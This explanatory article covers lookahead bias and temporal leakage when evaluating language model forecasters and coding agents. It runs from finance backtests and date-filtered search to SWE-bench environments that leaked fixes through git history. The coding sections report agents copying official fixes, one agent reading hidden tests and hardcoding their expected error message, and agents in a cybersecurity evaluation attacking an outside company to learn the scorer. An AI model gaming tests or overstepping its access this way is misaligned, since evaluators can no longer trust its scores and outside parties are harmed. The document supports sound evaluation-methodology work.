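# Lookahead bias and temporal information leakage in evaluating language model reasoning

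## What is lookahead bias in a language model evaluation?

Lookahead bias is the error in a measured score that arises when a predictor has information from after the date of its prediction. The term comes from finance, where analysts test trading strategies on old prices and have to make sure that the simulated trader never uses prices from after the date of a trade. It now also applies to large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it, because researchers increasingly test how well these models predict events in the same way. In a backtest, the evaluator picks a past date, asks the model to predict something that happened afterwards, and compares the prediction with the known outcome. The evaluator doesn't have to wait for the outcome, but the model's training text may already describe it.

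Take a case from Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. In July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million loan from a US government agency to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Suppose an evaluator gives a language model the news of the loan and asks whether Kodak's share price will go up or down on the next trading day. Three dates matter:

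- 28 July 2020, the day of the announcement, is the as-of date: the past date whose information the model may use.
- 29 July 2020 is the resolution date, when the outcome became known. The shares rose by roughly 318% during that day's trading.
- December 2023 is the training cutoff of Llama-3.3-70B, the model that Gao and colleagues tested. Its training data contain no text from after that point.

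News reports, retrospectives and analysts' commentary appeared during the 41 months between the as-of date and the cutoff, and much of this material was available for training. Gao and colleagues gave the model only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and let it answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If the same model reads the loan announcement and correctly predicts a rise, that is therefore very little evidence that it understands corporate finance. Kodak is an extreme case, because a share price that quadruples in a day attracts far more coverage than a typical day's trading. A model that can recall an outcome also does not necessarily use that memory when it has a headline to work from.

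A model can recall the answer to a question only if the question resolved before the model's training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) call a question "leakage-eligible" if it resolves after the as-of date but before the training cutoff, and "clean" if it resolves after the cutoff. The Kodak question would be clean for a model with a cutoff in June 2020. They also note that the test question itself need not appear in the training data, because people write about events after they happen. A model can learn the answer to "will country X enter a recession by Q4 2023?" from ordinary economic news published in 2024. Temporal leakage is this flow of information from after the as-of date into a prediction, and lookahead bias is its effect on the score. Leakage can cause almost no bias on an easy question, where a forecaster without the leaked information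 would have been nearly certain anyway.

### The term in finance

Finance researchers ran into this problem long before language models existed. Banz and Breen (1986), in *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, examined studies that combined share prices with company accounts from COMPUSTAT, a standard database. A firm whose financial year ends on 31 December may not report its earnings until weeks or months later, so a simulation that uses those earnings to buy shares on 1 January is trading on numbers that no investor had. Banz and Breen chose portfolios from COMPUSTAT and from a database without this problem. The returns differed significantly, by enough to change their conclusion about a hypothesis they were testing.

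*Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann, 2008) defines look-ahead bias as the use of information in a simulation that nobody would have had during the simulated period. It gives the example of an investor who puts a dollar into the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on 1 January 2001, spreads it equally over all 500 shares and holds them until the end of 2006. The investment returns 2.3% a year if the analyst uses the list of companies as it stood in 2001, and 6.4% a year if the analyst uses the list from the end of 2006. Over six years the dollar grows to about $1.15 in the first simulation and $1.45 in the second, which is biased. The higher return requires no skill from the investor, because a company whose value crashes tends to drop out of the index, and so the 2006 list leaves out most of the companies that collapsed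 along the way.

Daniel and colleagues argue that this mistake matters even though it seems obvious, because most professional databases of the time did not record past changes in an index's membership, and the list an analyst could easily get was the current one. When they repeated the exercise with the 500 largest US companies over ten-year periods between 1926 and 2006, the overstatement reached 8% a year, though in the first two decades they could not distinguish the average returns of the two portfolios. Careful researchers still make the error. According to Rice Business, the business school of Rice University, the researcher Duarte and co-authors failed to replicate several influential papers on options trading and traced the failure to look-ahead bias.

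### Data leakage in machine learning

Lookahead bias is one form of what machine learning researchers call leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to be predicted) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". In practice, a predictor may use only what would be available at the moment of prediction. To enforce this rule, the paper proposes a "learn-predict separation", in which the modeller keeps the material for learning apart from the cases to predict and makes only legitimate information available for each prediction. The definition also covers leaks that don't involve time. For example, the paper cites a 2011 contest to predict links in an anonymised social network, which a team won by working out who the anonymous users were.

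Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, put the definition in statistical terms. For them leakage is a spurious relationship between the predictor variables and the target, one that comes from the way researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Since the relationship does not exist in the population that the scientific claim is about, the measured performance is usually too good. Their taxonomy has three categories and eight types:

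| Category | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | The modeller scores the model on the data it learned from |
| | Joint pre-processing | Steps such as filling in missing values draw on training and test data together |
| | Joint feature selection | The modeller chooses predictors partly by how well they work on the test data |
| | Duplicates | The same record sits in both sets |
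| Illegitimate features | No subtypes | A predictor stands in for the outcome, or would not be available at prediction time |
| Test data from the wrong distribution | Temporal leakage | Test data come from before the training data |
| | Non-independence | Training and test records come from the same people or units |
| | Sampling bias | The test set misrepresents the population, for instance by leaving out borderline cases |

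Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers, across 17 fields, that document such errors in a total of 294 studies. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. They regard their count as a lower bound because most reviewers check only a paper's text, not its code. In law, one review found pitfalls, including temporal leakage, in 156 of the 171 papers it covered.

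The errors can also determine a field's conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil war and found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three cases and shrank to almost nothing in the fourth.

A language model backtest can have several of the types of leakage in this table at once. Training text from after the as-of date is temporal leakage, a copy of the test question in the training data is a duplicate, and a later news article in the prompt is an illegitimate feature. Kapoor and Narayanan use "temporal leakage" only for the order of training and test data. For language models, it is more helpful to apply the term to any information from after the as-of date, including documents the model reads during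 the test.

In medicine, the mistake can look natural. American hospitals assign diagnosis codes to each stay, largely for billing, and finalise them only after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using records of 422,534 admissions. All three had an AUROC of about 0.97, which means that, given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 97% of the time. The codes with the most weight included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Ramadan and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient who arrives with abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies days later. On the first day, when a prediction might help, a doctor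 could enter only the code for "unspecified abdominal pain".

Some of the leaks were much harder to spot. In one of the models, the 17th most important predictor was a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record a scratched eye when the patient is otherwise stable, so the code is a sign that the patient will survive. Few people reviewing the predictors one by one would remove it. Using codes from the same stay is also common. Of 92 published studies that used the same hospital's data to predict an event within a stay, 37 did so, although the data's documentation warns against it. The survey covers a single family of databases, so the rate elsewhere is unknown.

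### Why the usual remedies do not carry over

Modellers who hold their own data have good defences against lookahead bias. The simplest is a time-ordered split, in which they train on data up to a certain date and test on what comes after. A stricter method is purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado developed in 2017 for financial data. In ordinary cross-validation, the modeller divides the data into blocks and tests on each block in turn after training on the others. This is unreliable for time series whenever a day's outcome depends on the days that follow.

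Suppose a modeller splits 20 days of prices into five blocks of four and labels each day by what the price does over the next two days. With days 9 to 12 held out for testing, the label of day 8 depends on test days 9 and 10, and the label of day 12 depends on training days 13 and 14. Purging removes the overlapping observations from training, here days 7, 8, 13 and 14. An embargo then removes more observations after the test block, because prices may take time to reflect what happened during it. With 1,000 observations, a 5% embargo removes 50.

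All of these procedures work by choosing which records the model learns from. Someone who evaluates a finished language model can't make that choice, because the developer has already trained it, usually on text that outsiders cannot inspect. Splitting the evaluation data by date is still worth doing, but it doesn't change what the model was trained on. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of trading systems built on language models, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) found that 50 of 80 studies reported a time-consistent split. The other 30 have an obvious problem, but the 50 may have one too if their language models had already learned about the test period in training.

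Developers can in principle prevent lookahead bias by training a model only on text from before a strict cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (2026), which introduces twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, calls this the cleanest fix because any prediction about a later date is then free of lookahead bias by construction. But a strict cutoff is difficult to enforce. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model with a supposed cutoff of 1930 that correctly named the US president of 1936. The effective cutoffs of modern models also differ from the reported ones. Zhang and Stadie raise a separate objection to retraining a clean model as a proxy for a current one, because the clean model's cutoff would have to come before every question in the backtest, which would make it too out of date to represent the current model.

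Evaluators can still limit their questions to events after the training cutoff. Gao and colleagues accept that this eliminates the bias, but the period between a popular model's cutoff and the present is short, so there are few questions to test it on and the statistical evidence is weak. The method also works only if the model answers from memory, because a model with a search engine can look up an outcome from last week.

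### Kinds of forbidden information and how they get in

That last case shows why it helps to separate what leaks from how it reaches the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts a forecast as admissible only if it depends on nothing outside *I*ₜ, the information available strictly before the decision time *t*. It distinguishes feature leakage, where the inputs contain later information, from parametric leakage, where the training data contain the outcomes. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store whatever the model memorises. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark for the time limits of models' financial knowledge, likewise uses "parametric look-ahead bias" for the effect of memorised outcomes. Since a language model takes its inputs as text, "context leakage" is a better name for feature leakage, which can come through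 the prompt, search results, files or tool output.

Along either route, three kinds of information can arrive. The Kodak question illustrates them:

| | Parametric leakage (from training) | Context leakage (from what the model reads during the test) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | The model has memorised that Kodak's shares rose on 29 July | A search returns an article from August 2020 that reports the rise |
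| Later context | Training text covers the rest of the pandemic and how investors treated companies with a stake in COVID-19 drugs | A company profile from 2021 describes what became of the loan |
| A hint from the evaluator | The model has absorbed regularities of a published question set, such as a surplus of "no" answers | The prompt mentions that an expert expects "up" |

Zhang and Stadie similarly distinguish answer leakage, where the model has memorised the outcome, from evidence leakage, where it has absorbed later information that correlates with the outcome. An evaluator can test for a memorised answer by asking for it directly, as Gao and colleagues did. Later information is harder to detect because there is no single fact to ask for. A model may be unable to state what Kodak's shares did on any given day and still forecast better because its training data covered how 2020 turned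 out.

Hints differ in that they come from the people who run the test. Some are accidental. An evaluator who asks about Kodak on 28 July 2020, out of all possible companies and dates, probably chose them because something notable happened next. Other hints are deliberate, as when researchers plant a clue to check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Leakage through the context also occurs outside forecasting. For example, a coding agent asked to fix an old bug may find the actual fix in the project's version history.

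Whether any of this counts as a leak depends on the rules of the task. Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide illegitimate features into subtypes because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the subject and varies from problem to problem. They cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it, which makes the task trivial. The same variable would be sensible in a model that predicts strokes, provided the drugs were prescribed before the stroke. Ramadan and colleagues similarly consider it fair to use codes for chronic conditions, such as diabetes, carried over from earlier visits.

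Whether a piece of information counts as a leak in a language model evaluation depends on what the model is allowed to use, so an evaluator who hasn't written that down has no basis for calling anything a leak. Kodak's 318% rise belongs in an answer about the company's history, but it is a leak if the question has an as-of date of 28 July. A remark that "an expert expects up" is useful evidence in a working forecasting system, but it spoils a test of whether the model can reach the answer unaided. Dates alone may not be enough to identify a leak. In the hospital data, staff assign the flag that marks a condition as "present on admission" after they have coded the diagnoses, so the flag is not a safe filter. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend using the time when the system stored each item, and stating when each type of variable became available.

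### Scores and written reasoning

Measuring the damage requires a score. For yes-or-no questions the usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *P* and the outcome *Y*, where *Y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*P* − *Y*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25 every time. Suppose an honest forecaster gives Kodak's shares a 0.6 chance of rising, and they rise. The score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If a vague memory of later coverage moves a model's forecast from 0.6 to 0.8, its score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Moving halfway to the outcome removes three quarters of the error because the score squares the distance. Zhang and Stadie show that, in general, a model that moves a fraction *w* of the way from its honest forecast to the outcome gains *w*(2 − *w*) of what full recall would have gained. At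 *w* = 0.3, it gains 51% of the full-recall improvement, so a leak can distort a backtest even if the model has not memorised the answer.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event, given everything available on the as-of date, is *q*, then the average score of a forecast *P* is (*P* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when *P* equals *q*, so the second is the lowest average score a forecaster can get using only information available on that date. For events with a 60% chance, it is 0.24. A model that averages 0.05 on such events must have information that wasn't available then. Evaluators never know *q* for real events, so they can't identify a leak from the score alone. A good score might reflect skill, leakage, or recency, which is the legitimate advantage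 a model has on events close to its training cutoff because it knows their background better.

A score also doesn't show how the model reached its answer, so evaluators often examine the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Its value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, or how accurately it describes what produced the answer. Xu and colleagues caution that a coherent chain of thought is not necessarily faithful, as models can reach conclusions that their preceding steps do not support. A model could write sensible paragraphs about demand for drug ingredients and then predict a rise in Kodak's shares because of what it had memorised about 29 July.

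A counterfactual test examines what influenced a model's answer without relying on its written reasoning. The evaluator runs the same question again with the suspect information removed or changed, and compares the answers. In the Kodak example, the evaluator could keep the loan announcement but replace Kodak's name with an invented one. If the model's confidence in a rise then falls sharply, the name contributed to that confidence. The model may have remembered the share price, or it may have used background about Kodak that any investor had on 28 July 2020 and that it was entitled to use.

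## How does later information enter through searches, files and question design?

Many forecasting systems search the web for recent news. In a backtest, the evaluator has to exclude pages published after the as-of date, and most rely on the search engine's date filter to do this. Google's "before:" operator, for example, should return only pages from before a given day.

### Date-filtered web search

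In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well these filters work on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They used the day each question opened as its as-of date. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, and the team collected roughly 100 pages per question through Google's filter, then did the same with DuckDuckGo's. The model gpt-oss-120b graded every page from 0 to 4, with 0 for no relevant later information, 2 for a weak hint, 3 for a major clue and 4 for giving away the answer.

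About a third of the pages contained information from after the as-of date. Since one such page can spoil a question, the share of questions affected was much higher. Google returned at least one page with a grade of 3 or 4 for 71% of questions, and a page with the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Two people graded 134 pages by hand and agreed with the model on 76% of them. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades, so they make the exact percentages uncertain but don't change the overall scale of the problem.

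Pages containing later information can pass a date filter because the filter uses a page's recorded date, while the model reads the page as it looks today. For a question opened in November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024, the search returned a 2017 missile database that its maintainers had kept updating through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but the page listed related stories, including one about a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on the page doesn't solve the problem either. For a question about new NATO members, the search returned a page "last updated" in 2020 that mentions Finland joining in 2023.

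A page can even leak an outcome by omitting an event. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that mentioned no war. Leakage is most common for older questions, because pages have had longer to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025 questions.

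Hindsight can also affect which pages a search engine returns. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works. Such an article may contain nothing from after the as-of date, but a search engine of the time would have been unlikely to return it for that query. Their strong hypothesis is that Google applies today's ranking methods to old pages, so the results reflect what became important later. They can't rerun the 2018 search engine to check this.

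To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its training cutoff, so that it could not have memorised the outcomes. They varied which of the Google pages it read:

| Pages the model read | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information (grade 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
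| Weak hint to full answer (grades 2–4) | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Major clue or full answer (grades 3–4) | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Full answer only (grade 4) | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages, the model's mean score was barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. The median was better, at 0.10, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.68 on the correct answer. A minority of confident mistakes must therefore have pulled the mean up. With strongly leaking pages, the mean improved to 0.108. The model did no better with clean pages than with no pages, which suggests that hindsight in the search ranking did not help much on these questions.

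The gap between 0.242 and 0.108 doesn't estimate how much a typical backtest exaggerates, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, and in the leaking conditions the model read only leaking pages. In a real search, those five pages would be mixed with about seventy clean ones. The same model also judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread a page the same way in both roles. Finding out how often a forecaster relied on leaking pages requires checking the individual claims in its rationale, not just counting the pages.

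Paleka and colleagues point out that adding a second filter to discard any page with later information can still overstate a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reported in March that a merger was certain, then corrected the article in June when the merger collapsed. A forecaster in March would have read the original and made a bad prediction. The filter removes the corrected article, so the forecaster in the backtest never sees the misleading report. Financial data have the same problem. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures.

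A better solution is to save copies of pages before the outcome is known and let the model search only those. The company FutureSearch does this, but El Lahib and colleagues note that it still uses live Google results to rank the saved pages. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by simple word matching or with an older model, although either would make the search results worse. El Lahib and colleagues did not test any of these remedies, so it is unclear how much leakage each would leave.

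### Clues in the choice of questions

A backtest can leak later information even if the model reads only the question. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage and explain it with a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks you to bet on whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, you should bet on "yes". Nobody could confirm a "no" until 2040, so the traveller could already know the answer only if it were "yes".

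Their more realistic example is a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. An evaluator who builds a backtest in 2025 looks for old questions that have since resolved. If she had still been alive in 2025, the question would have been open and the evaluator would have left it out. The answer is therefore "no" in every 2025 backtest that includes the question. If an honest forecaster in 2021 had given her a 40% chance, that forecast would get a Brier score of 0.16. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can answer 0% and get a perfect score without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

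Some published forecasting datasets include questions whose answers can be inferred from the fact that they have already resolved. For example, a dataset by Halawi and colleagues includes the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, among questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Only a "yes" could have resolved that early. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of that dataset has this flaw, and that at least 10% of the questions in another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, are trivial for a forecaster who knows they resolved by August 2024. Even these small shares could affect comparisons between good forecasters, whose scores often differ only slightly.

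The problem is worse when evaluators write the questions afterwards from news reports, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. It comes from a dataset by Dai and colleagues. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they admit the estimate is subjective. More objectively, even weak classifiers got over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts, although Dai and colleagues had tried to balance the dataset by adding altered versions of questions with the opposite answer.

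Later events can also keep questions out of a test set. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, and a question generator that works from the news will rarely produce a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could well have faced that question, for which the right answer was zero.

Paleka and colleagues recommend including a question only if every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test. Under this rule, the question about the Queen would have had to wait until 2026. The Kodak question passes because either a rise or a fall could have been verified by the next evening, but the choice to ask about Kodak on that particular day is still a clue. The rule also reduces the number of usable questions, which is often small already.

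Later information can leak through a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions written by the company that runs a chat product, not by the evaluator. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude, whose training cutoff was November 2024, mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Anyone who ran a backtest on US politics through that product would have given the model the election result.

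### Code benchmarks that contained the answer

Tests of programming ability are structured like backtests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes bugs that developers of public software have already fixed. The evaluator restores the project to its state just before the fix, so that moment is effectively the as-of date. An AI agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, then receives the original bug report and succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests.

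Most software projects record their history with Git, which saves each change as a "commit". A copy of a project normally includes all of its commits. Setting the files back to an earlier state doesn't delete later commits, and an agent can display them with a single command. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) found later commits, including the official fixes, in the containers (self-contained test environments) of SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench with bugs in several programming languages. The code that built the containers removed later commits for Python projects but not for the others. An agent could take the number of a proposed change from the task description, search the history for it and copy the fix.

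To delete the commits fully, the evaluator has to remove the labels that point to them and also run a clean-up command that erases the data. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) notes that removing the labels alone leaves a commit's contents in Git's database, where anyone with its identifier can still retrieve them. In that project, an automatic check for surviving commits after the clean-up stopped 12 runs before they began.

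Several groups have compared scores in the original and cleaned environments. Zheng and colleagues ran eight models on 300 tasks before and after removing the later commits. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, did the same for SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports tests by the coding company Cursor, which removed the whole history and blocked nearly all web access. The table gives a selection of their results:

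| Comparison | Model | Change in share of tasks solved (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: SWE-bench Multilingual, later commits removed | Opus 4.7 | −8.0 |
| | Kimi 2.6 | −5.0 |
| | Qwen 3.6-flash | −2.0 |
| Gupta and colleagues: SWE-bench Pro, later commits removed | Qwen3-Coder Next | −14.4 |
| | Opus 4.6 | −6.9 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −3.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.5 |
| Jain: SWE-bench Pro, all history removed and web restricted | Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | −20.7 |
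| | Opus 4.8 Max | −14.1 |
| | Opus 4.6 | Less than 1 point |

Zheng and colleagues tested eight models, and none scored higher after the clean-up. They ran each configuration only once, and a two-point drop is six tasks, so chance could explain the smaller changes, but it is a less plausible explanation for the pattern across all eight models.

In Gupta and colleagues' main comparison of 13 models, three lost more than three points and the other ten changed by about one point or less. The difference seems to arise because some models read a project's history during ordinary exploration and others don't. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the history before editing any file, its score in the original containers rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. In the cleaned containers, without that instruction, it scored 49.7%. Some of the increase may come from reading older commits, which is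 allowed. A run with the same instruction in the cleaned containers would help show how much.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later commits from its environments, according to Jain, but agents can also find the fixes on the web. Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's history. Agents can also infer that a bug is old. One tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the installed copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution.

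### Is reading the history cheating?

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, argue that an agent that reads the project's history is not misbehaving. In one case, the bug was reported as a recurrence of issue 56. The agent searched the history for that number, found a commit with exactly the change it needed and followed it almost line for line. Le and colleagues remark that a developer with the same task "would do exactly the same thing". They call the leak structural, meaning the fault lies with the benchmark, which supplies the answer along with the question.

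That justifies the agent's behaviour but not its score. A developer fixing a new bug can read old commits but not the fix, which nobody has written yet. The commit here appears to have been the earlier repair of issue 56. If so, a developer at the time could have used it too, and it would not be a leak under a rule based on the as-of date. Le and colleagues count it as a leak because it gives away the solution, and their standard environment contains only a single commit. The right rule depends on whether the benchmark should measure how well an agent works in a real project or how well it repairs code unaided.

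*FrogNano* (2026), which describes how to train a small coding agent, gives rules for distinguishing leaks from legitimate use of a project's history. A commit that appears in Git's ordinary log belongs to the past and is fair to read. A commit is a leak if it comes after the task's starting point, cites the same issue number as the task and changes the same files as the official fix. Copying the text of the fix is not a leak if that text was already in the project.

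*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) takes a much blunter approach, forbidding web access and the Git commands that display history. Where those commands can't be disabled, it counts a successful run as a failure if the agent used one, even if the agent read only permitted history. However, a date rule doesn't catch everything that makes a task too easy. After cleaning, *Code Isn't Memory* still found five runs in which the agent had looked at an older commit that changed a file the fix also changes. The evaluators could not remove those commits without changing the task.

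A benchmark's designers can avoid much of this by choosing a cutoff date before they choose the tasks. In *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) froze two projects around the end of 2025 and based the tasks only on changes that developers merged afterwards. They also removed the names of the relevant files from the prompts, because the agent's task was to identify those files. These steps control what the agent reads, but a model with a later training cutoff could still have seen the changes in training.

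The test environment may also contain information about the test itself. In an early version of Le and colleagues' setup, agents could open a folder that contained the official fix and the evaluators' tests. One of Cursor's agents obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its code. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, agents attacked an outside company's systems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents, and co-investigator Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Information about scoring spoils a test in the same way as later information, even when it predates the as-of date. Some researchers deliberately plant leaked grading code as a hint.

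### Removing the source and running the test again

The experiments on search results and on code both run a counterfactual test on a whole set of tasks instead of a single question. As Gupta and colleagues put it, if the later information made no difference, removing it should not lower the score by more than ordinary variation between runs. Nobody has to interpret the model's reasoning. This test is harder to apply to logical leakage, because there is no document to remove. The evaluator can drop the affected questions, but then the two scores come from different sets of questions.

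The drop in a model's score after a source is removed measures how much that model gained from the source under one set of instructions, so it can vary between tests of the same benchmark. Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points on SWE-bench Pro in Gupta and colleagues' test and less than one point in Cursor's, although Cursor removed more. The two groups used different prompts and different software to run the agent. Jain notes that attempts to look up the fix became more common when the prompt told the model not to stop working.

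The drop can also be small even when the model often looked up the answer. Cursor's audit found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. Since it solved 87.1% of tasks, these attempts made up about 55% of all tasks. Yet its score fell by only 14.1 points in the stricter environment, which suggests that it could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without the fix. The cleaned score is therefore useful for judging what the model can do, but finding out how it behaves requires reading the logs. Simple counts from logs can still miss many cases. Gupta and colleagues counted only solved tasks in which the agent had displayed the exact commit with the official fix. They regard the result (5.3% of tasks for GPT-5.4) as a lower bound, because neighbouring commits can reveal the same change.

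The test can also overstate leakage. Deleting a project's entire history removes old commits that the agent was entitled to read, and cutting off the web removes ordinary documentation. Part of the resulting drop in performance may come from losing this legitimate help.

The test's most serious gap is that it only covers sources the evaluator can remove. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual in containers without later commits, with and without network access. Cutting off the network lowered the models' scores by 9 to 13 points, but a panel of three AI judges still found that the agent had successfully used a shortcut in 24% to 34% of the runs without a network. With no later commits or network available, these shortcuts most likely came from the model's memory of the official fix from training, which no change to the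 environment can remove. The judges were the same three models being evaluated, though people who checked a sample of one model's runs agreed with them on 82% of these verdicts.

Ludwig and colleagues then told the agents not to use remembered solutions. Among runs without network access, the share with a successful shortcut fell to between 4% and 9%. The scores hardly changed, and for two of the three models they rose by about two points. The models may never have needed to remember the fix, or they may have kept using their memory of it in ways the judges could no longer detect, since an instruction does not erase what a model learned in training.

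## How can recall of an outcome be told apart from a forecast?

Evaluators can't delete a memory from a trained model the way they can delete later commits from a test environment, but they can instead test what the model remembers. This is easiest with events that nobody could have predicted, because forecasting skill can't explain a correct answer.

### Events that nobody could have predicted

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give this idea a formal basis by splitting an outcome *Y* into two parts:

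*Y* = μ + ε

Here μ is the best prediction that the information available on the as-of date allows, and ε is the surprise, which that information can't predict. A forecast based only on that information can't be correlated with the surprise. If a model's forecasts tend to be higher when the surprise is positive, the model must be using other information. Evaluators can rarely separate μ from ε, so Sarkar and Vafa looked for cases where the outcome is almost entirely surprise.

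Their first case was the pandemic. They took 1,000 earnings calls (in which a company's managers present its results to investors) from September to November 2019, before the term "COVID-19" existed. They gave the model Llama-2 70B the opening of each call and asked it to predict the company's risks in 2020, using only information up to the date of the call. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, and in 12.2% when they left out the instruction about dates.

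They also looked for subtler leakage by comparing these answers with predictions for 2019 based on calls from 2018. The share of answers that mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak was 2.2% for 2019 and 8.0% for 2020. Adding "supply chain" to the search terms raised the shares to 19.7% and 26.6%. Subtracting the first pair of shares from the second shows that answers mentioning supply chains but neither disease term rose only from 17.5% to 18.6%. That increase could easily be chance, so the evidence for leakage beyond explicit mentions of disease is weak.

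The second case was close elections, which researchers commonly treat as unpredictable. Sarkar and Vafa collected 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022, gave the model short biographies of the top two candidates and asked it to pick the likelier winner. It was right 70% to 80% of the time, even in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, where guessing would give about 50%. The result doesn't show whether the model had memorised the winners or got them from the biographies, which came from the website Ballotpedia and may have been updated after the vote.

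A positive result on these tests proves leakage if the event was unpredictable, but a negative result proves very little, because a model that never writes "COVID-19" can still use what it learned about 2020. Suitable events are also rare, and a test based on the pandemic can't show whether a backtest set in 2014 has leakage.

### Asking for the figure itself

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, used a method that works for any published data series. They gave GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023, the name of a statistic and a date, and asked for the value. The table compares its average errors for dates from 1990 up to the cutoff with those for dates from the cutoff to February 2025:

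| Figure requested | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| US GDP growth | 0.15 percentage points | 0.95 percentage points |
| Yield on 10-year US government bonds | 0.06 percentage points | 0.48 percentage points |
| Closing level of the S&P 500 | 0.61% | 16.87% |

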